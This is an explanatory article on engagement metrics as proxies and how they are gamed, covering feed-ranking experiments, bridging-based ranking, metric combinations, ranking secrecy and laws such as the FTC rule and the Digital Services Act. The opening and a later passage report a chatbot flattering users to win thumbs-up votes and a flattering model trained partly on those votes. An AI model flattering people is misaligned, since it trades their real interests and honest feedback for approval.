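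Flattery is the most difficult case because it can satisfy one of a person's wants while working against another. Someone who shows a chatbot a weak business plan may well want praise, but they also want the business to succeed. A vote taken straight after the answer measures only whether the chatbot satisfied the first want. By the time anyone can measure the second, the person may have lost their money.

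## What happens when the metric, the payment rule or the law changes

The companies in all six cases have changed a metric or a payment rule at least once, but outsiders can rarely compare the new version with the old one. Amazon's caps and Spotify's minimum number of plays applied to everyone, so nobody can say what would have happened without them. The evidence is better for social media feeds, because researchers and companies have randomly assigned users to different rankings.

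### Asking users what they want to see

The most direct alternative to ranking by engagement is to show people the posts they say they want. Smitha Milli and her colleagues explored this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, the study described earlier that compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed. It involved 806 American users in February 2023. (People could take part up to four times, which probably explains why Immorlica and her colleagues counted 1,730 participants.)

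Anger was 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much posts normally vary) higher in the ranked posts, and 0.75 higher among political posts. Hostility towards the other political side was 0.24 higher. Users very slightly preferred the ranked posts overall (0.06), but among political posts they preferred the ranked ones less (−0.18).

Milli and her colleagues then simulated a third feed using the ten posts each person most wanted to see, out of the 20 or so they had rated in the other two feeds. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one, but it became less partisan almost entirely by dropping posts from the other political side. It also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on their opponents.

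This drawback may be avoidable. Users could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many posts tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and the feed did not fill up with posts from the reader's own side. A real platform would also have far more than 20 posts to choose from, perhaps including more polite ones from opponents. But nobody used the simulated feeds, so the study cannot show whether people would keep coming back to them.

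In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) suggest that some kinds of engagement are much worse proxies than others. They asked 715 American X users about their basic values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. People mostly followed accounts that shared their values (an average correlation of 0.30). But the posts that X's algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to express values that the user ranked lower (−0.15). The mismatch was greater for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study it disappeared for Republicans.

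Likes and reposts went mainly to posts that matched the user's values. Replies followed users' values less closely, and Democrats' replies went slightly more often to posts that conflicted with their values. Code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted the predicted chance of a reply up to 27 times as heavily as that of a like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. They have not tested this directly, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. If they are right, X could improve its ranking without surveys by giving replies less weight.

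### What platforms have learned from surveys and quality scores

Companies have tested many such changes privately. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. A non-engagement signal is evidence about a post other than what users do with it, such as a survey answer or a reviewer's rating. The workshop is a rare source of inside knowledge, but some of its conclusions depend on unpublished company experiments.

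Five of the seven platforms used surveys about individual posts. Because very few people answer, the platforms train models to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in individual answers. Averaging over thousands of viewers could be more accurate, but that isn't possible for a new post that few people have seen.

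The wording of the question also matters. Most people will agree that a post was "worth your time", so YouTube has offered choices as strong as "absolutely outstanding" to separate good videos from merely acceptable ones. The "worth your time" question can still be useful. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook included predicted answers to it when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

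A platform can survey users at random, which makes it hard for a creator to send fans to vote. Buttons for reporting or hiding a post lack this protection. People on Twitter have used them against rivals, and some platforms now limit how much these signals count or give less weight to users they do not trust. The buttons can still be useful: in 2022 Facebook used them to predict which posts people would dislike, and this reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

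Two long experiments show how short tests can mislead companies. Facebook removed some of its quality scores, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of adverts, for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and overtaken a comparison group's. Most companies decide whether to launch a change after a week or two, when Facebook's quality scores and YouTube's demotions would both have appeared to reduce engagement.

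Success in these experiments still meant that people used the platform more. Several companies told the workshop that some survey-based predictions were associated with higher long-term use, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Changes in overall satisfaction are much harder to detect. In a 2018 Facebook test, the new score for "meaningful social interactions" increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by just 0.5%.

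### Turning the ranking off

Some critics prefer a chronological feed, which leaves creators no engagement ranking to exploit. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and his colleagues worked with Meta to give consenting Facebook and Instagram users such a feed (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Over three months, the time these users spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

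Users with the chronological feed saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both Facebook and Instagram. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the share of untrustworthy content rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Facebook's normal feed used quality scores as well as predictions of engagement, and the chronological feed removed both, so the increase does not mean that engagement ranking protects people from falsehoods.

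Neither this experiment nor two others in the same project noticeably affected political attitudes, according to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. But Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the study, so the comparison group did not have the usual feed. The experiment therefore measured the effect of replacing Facebook's election-season ranking, which may have been less harmful than its usual ranking.

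*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with this kind of result. In summer 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm became more engaged and somewhat more conservative on current issues, and were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Moving from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. Neither change affected how people felt about the two parties.

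X's algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching it off. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so follows prompted by the algorithm can still affect what that person sees. This helps explain why turning an algorithm off may not undo its effects. However, the people who started on the chronological feed were the 24% who were not using X's default. They may have been easier to influence, which would partly explain the difference.

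### Changing which posts the ranking favours

More recent experiments keep an algorithm but change what it promotes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X without the company's help in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to a server. A language model there checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. Posts with at least four counted as polarising. The extension then rearranged the feed before the participant saw it.

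The experiment lasted ten days in summer 2024, with feeds left unchanged for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it. In one part, the extension moved polarising posts far down the feed for some participants. They ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a group with an unchanged feed. In the other part, the extension added more of these posts, and participants became 2.5 degrees colder. These opposite results are good evidence that the posts caused the change. Both effects were small, and the first could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

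Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on engagement from showing people fewer polarising posts, and concluded that any effect was probably small. Their figures don't justify that conclusion. People shown fewer of these posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the group with unchanged feeds, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. These differences could be due to chance, but if they are real, a platform would notice 38% fewer reposts and 16% fewer likes.

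In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test from September 2024 to February 2025. They assigned 9,386 American users to an unchanged feed or to one of five alternatives, each of which worked on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Some promoted constructive posts, one added news from reliable sources, and one showed posts that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.

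Taken together, the five alternative feeds narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees. On average, people spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, mostly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. The feeds did not improve well-being, knowledge of the news or empathy for political opponents.

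The researchers planned to examine ten main outcomes. If none of the feeds had an effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one result would pass the usual 5% significance test. The reduction in polarisation needed only to pass that test to count, so it would be weak evidence alone, but it is more convincing because Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect.

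Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, partly because creators would have a reason to make more constructive posts. Creators might instead learn to make hostile posts that the software classifies as constructive. Neither experiment could test how creators would respond, because each changed too few feeds to give them a reason to adapt.

### Bridging-based ranking

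Bridging-based ranking favours content that people who usually disagree both approve of. Suppose 700 left-wing and 300 right-wing users see two posts:

| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Approval overall | Lower of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 630 (90%) | 30 (10%) | 66% | 10% |
| B | 420 (60%) | 180 (60%) | 60% | 60% |

Ranking by total approval puts post A first, but a simple bridging rule that scores each post by its approval from the side that likes it less puts post B first.

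Platforms do not need to ask people about their politics. X's Community Notes, through which volunteers add corrections to posts, learns the raters' viewpoints from their past ratings. In simplified form, it looks for the numbers that best fit

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

If only people on one side like a note, the last term accounts for their approval. The note's helpfulness score is high only if people with different viewpoints rate it well, and X uses that score to decide whether to display the note.

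There is some evidence that content approved of by both political sides tends to be better. In 2020, Facebook found that comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be much better, and were less likely to be bullying, than those that drew it from one side. But in the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the feed closest to the rule in the table, which showed political posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value, did not significantly reduce polarisation, and people spent less time on X. Two other feeds did reduce polarisation significantly. One promoted constructive language and demoted hostile posts, and the other added news.

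Bridging makes some kinds of gaming harder. Someone would need 177 fake accounts approving of B to push it above A in the ranking by total approval. Pushing A above B under the bridging rule would take 376 fake accounts, and the software would have to classify all of them as right-wing. An organised group could achieve this by rating other posts as right-wing users do until the accounts had a convincing history.

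However, the bridging rule could make it easier to block a post. If the platform promoted only posts with at least 50% approval, stopping B would take 201 fake disapprovals under the ordinary count, but only 61 from apparently right-wing accounts under the bridging rule, because there are fewer real right-wing users to outvote.

Creators could also adapt without fake accounts, by posting things that may please both sides without bridging any disagreement, such as a photograph of a puppy or an attack on a group that neither side belongs to. Where software scores posts by their language, a creator could have a chatbot rewrite an insult in a thoughtful tone. A true statement that one side dislikes would do badly even if nobody tried to game the system.

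### Several metrics instead of one

Thomas and Uminsky recommend using a set of metrics, partly because a set is harder to game than a single metric. But most large platforms already combine many predictions into a weighted sum, which is again a single number. Facebook's interaction score combined likes, comments and reshares, and people trying to exploit it concentrated on comments, which raised the score most for the effort.

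Adding a second metric stops a trick only if the trick loses more on that metric than it gains on the first, after weighting. For example, if a service's score is half viewing time and half satisfaction, a trick that raises viewing time by four points and lowers satisfaction by one still raises the score by 1.5. The service could instead require every video to reach a minimum on both measures. The trick would then fail for videos just above the satisfaction minimum, but creators whose videos are well above it could still use the trick.

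Combining metrics is more useful against honest error. In the earlier example where a metric was the goal plus an equally variable error, an item that scored 10 had an average true value of 5. If a service averages *k* such metrics with independent errors, the true value of an item with an average score of 10 is

10 × *k* / (*k* + 1),

or 6.7 with two metrics and 8 with four. The benefit disappears if the same thing inflates them all. For example, a bot can play a song, like it and add it to a playlist, and flattery can raise both a chatbot's votes and its return visits.

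A company can also train a model on one metric and use another to judge it for release. OpenAI partly trained its flattering model on thumbs-up votes and then used those votes to help decide whether to release it. Flattery would have been less likely to pass if the release had depended on a measure kept out of training, such as expert ratings of honesty. That measure would gradually become a target too if staff kept adjusting the model until it passed, but more slowly than if the model were trained on it directly. The company could replace the test questions regularly to counter this.

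### Should the formula be secret?

Companies often keep the details of their ranking secret to make gaming harder. Someone who knows that a reply can count as much as 27 likes will try to provoke replies, but without that information they may waste months on the wrong tactic. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding how a computer system works can slow down attackers.

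Security experts consider it dangerous to rely on secrecy because a weakness exists whether or not anyone has published it, and secrecy keeps away outsiders who might have found it and helped to fix it. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy stole the whole system.

This principle applies only partly to rankings. A good cipher stays safe when everything else about it is published because its users keep a small key secret, but a ranking formula has no such key. If the formula gives too much weight to comments, anyone who reads it can learn what to exploit, and the company may not have a better proxy to replace them.

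Secrecy also offers limited protection. Facebook's 2018 weights did not become public until 2021, but political parties, publishers and foreign page networks had worked out what did well long before then. Secrecy may handicap careful creators more than spammers, because someone who posts hundreds of AI-generated pictures a week can discover the rules by trial and error, while someone who spends a month on each video cannot.

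Outsiders have trouble checking what a platform does. Epstein and colleagues could suggest an explanation for their results partly because Twitter had published some of its code. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) reports that companies increasingly restrict cooperation with researchers and access to data. Researchers can get around these restrictions with browser extensions, but these are expensive to build and need willing participants. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, they also did not work in mobile apps, where people do most of their viewing.

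A platform can disclose information in stages, starting with a small group. Security researchers commonly report a flaw to the company first and publish it after the company has had time to fix it. A platform could similarly give approved researchers its current weights and experiment results, then publish old weights after replacing them. Hall and colleagues also cite a warning from Bruce Schneier, the security expert who explained the Kindle scam, that openness helps only if people study the code and developers fix problems quickly.

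### What the law covers

Some laws restrict people who fake engagement but may leave the metric unchanged. Others restrict the platform's own pursuit of engagement but may do little about fake accounts.

#### The American rule on fake reviews and followers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a rule against fake reviews in August 2024, and it took effect that October. The rule bans businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews, and from offering rewards for reviews that are required to be positive or negative. It also bans people from selling or buying fake followers, views, plays, likes and similar signs of popularity if they knew or should have known these were fake and the purpose is to misrepresent someone's importance for commercial gain. A court can impose a penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation. In December 2025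 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies it suspected of breaking the rule.

The rule covers only gaming that involves deception about the count or the reviewer. It does not cover padded videos, angry posts that real people answer, or a platform that chooses to maximise minutes. It might not even suit a case like Michael Smith's, because the rule is about appearing more popular than one is, while he wanted royalties and tried to keep each song inconspicuous. Prosecutors used the much older law against wire fraud.

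#### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act deals more directly with the platform's target. Online platforms, apart from small ones, must explain the main criteria their recommenders use and why some matter more than others. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. These larger platforms must assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks to mental health and risks from fake or automated use, so the law also covers some gaming of metrics. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

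The evidence on user controls suggests that a right to another feed will have little effect if people have to look for the option. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. When Meta showed like counts by default, only 0.72% of users chose to hide them. When it hid them by default, 35% left them hidden. The duty to reduce risks could have more effect, because it can require a company to change everyone's feed.

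The Commission has used this duty against designs it considers addictive. In April 2024 it opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app whose users earned points towards rewards by doing tasks such as watching videos. That August TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the reward scheme from the EU. Here the law removed a payment for engagement altogether, though TikTok paid it to viewers rather than creators.

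The Commission opened a wider case against TikTok in February 2024 and one against Meta in May. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke the law. It suggested that TikTok would have to change the basic design of its service, including the recommender. TikTok rejected the findings, and it can reply formally and offer changes before the Commission decides whether to fine it.

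The Act also gives approved researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms to study these risks. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. If companies comply, researchers could get the evidence on recommendations that outsiders lacked when they tried to study YouTube before 2019.

#### The American trials of 2026

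In the United States, people who say social media harmed them have sued social media companies over the design of their products. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what users post, so the plaintiffs focused on features such as endless scrolling, automatic playback and notifications.

The first of these personal injury cases to reach a jury was in Los Angeles. A young woman known in court papers as K.G.M. said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. The companies denied that their products had caused her problems.

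The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case the state brought under its consumer protection law. The case was mainly about whether Meta had misled the public about children's safety on its platforms, including the risk of sexual exploitation, so it is less relevant to the use of engagement as a target.

Both cases concerned the companies' own conduct, so neither would directly stop a creator from padding a video or a page owner from posting pictures of imaginary sick children. The Los Angeles verdict does not bind juries in the thousands of similar lawsuits, and appeal courts can overturn such verdicts. The $6 million is trivial for companies of this size. But if many other plaintiffs won similar sums, each additional minute of a child's viewing would add to the companies' legal costs as well as their advertising revenue, and they would have a financial reason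 to stop maximising children's viewing time.
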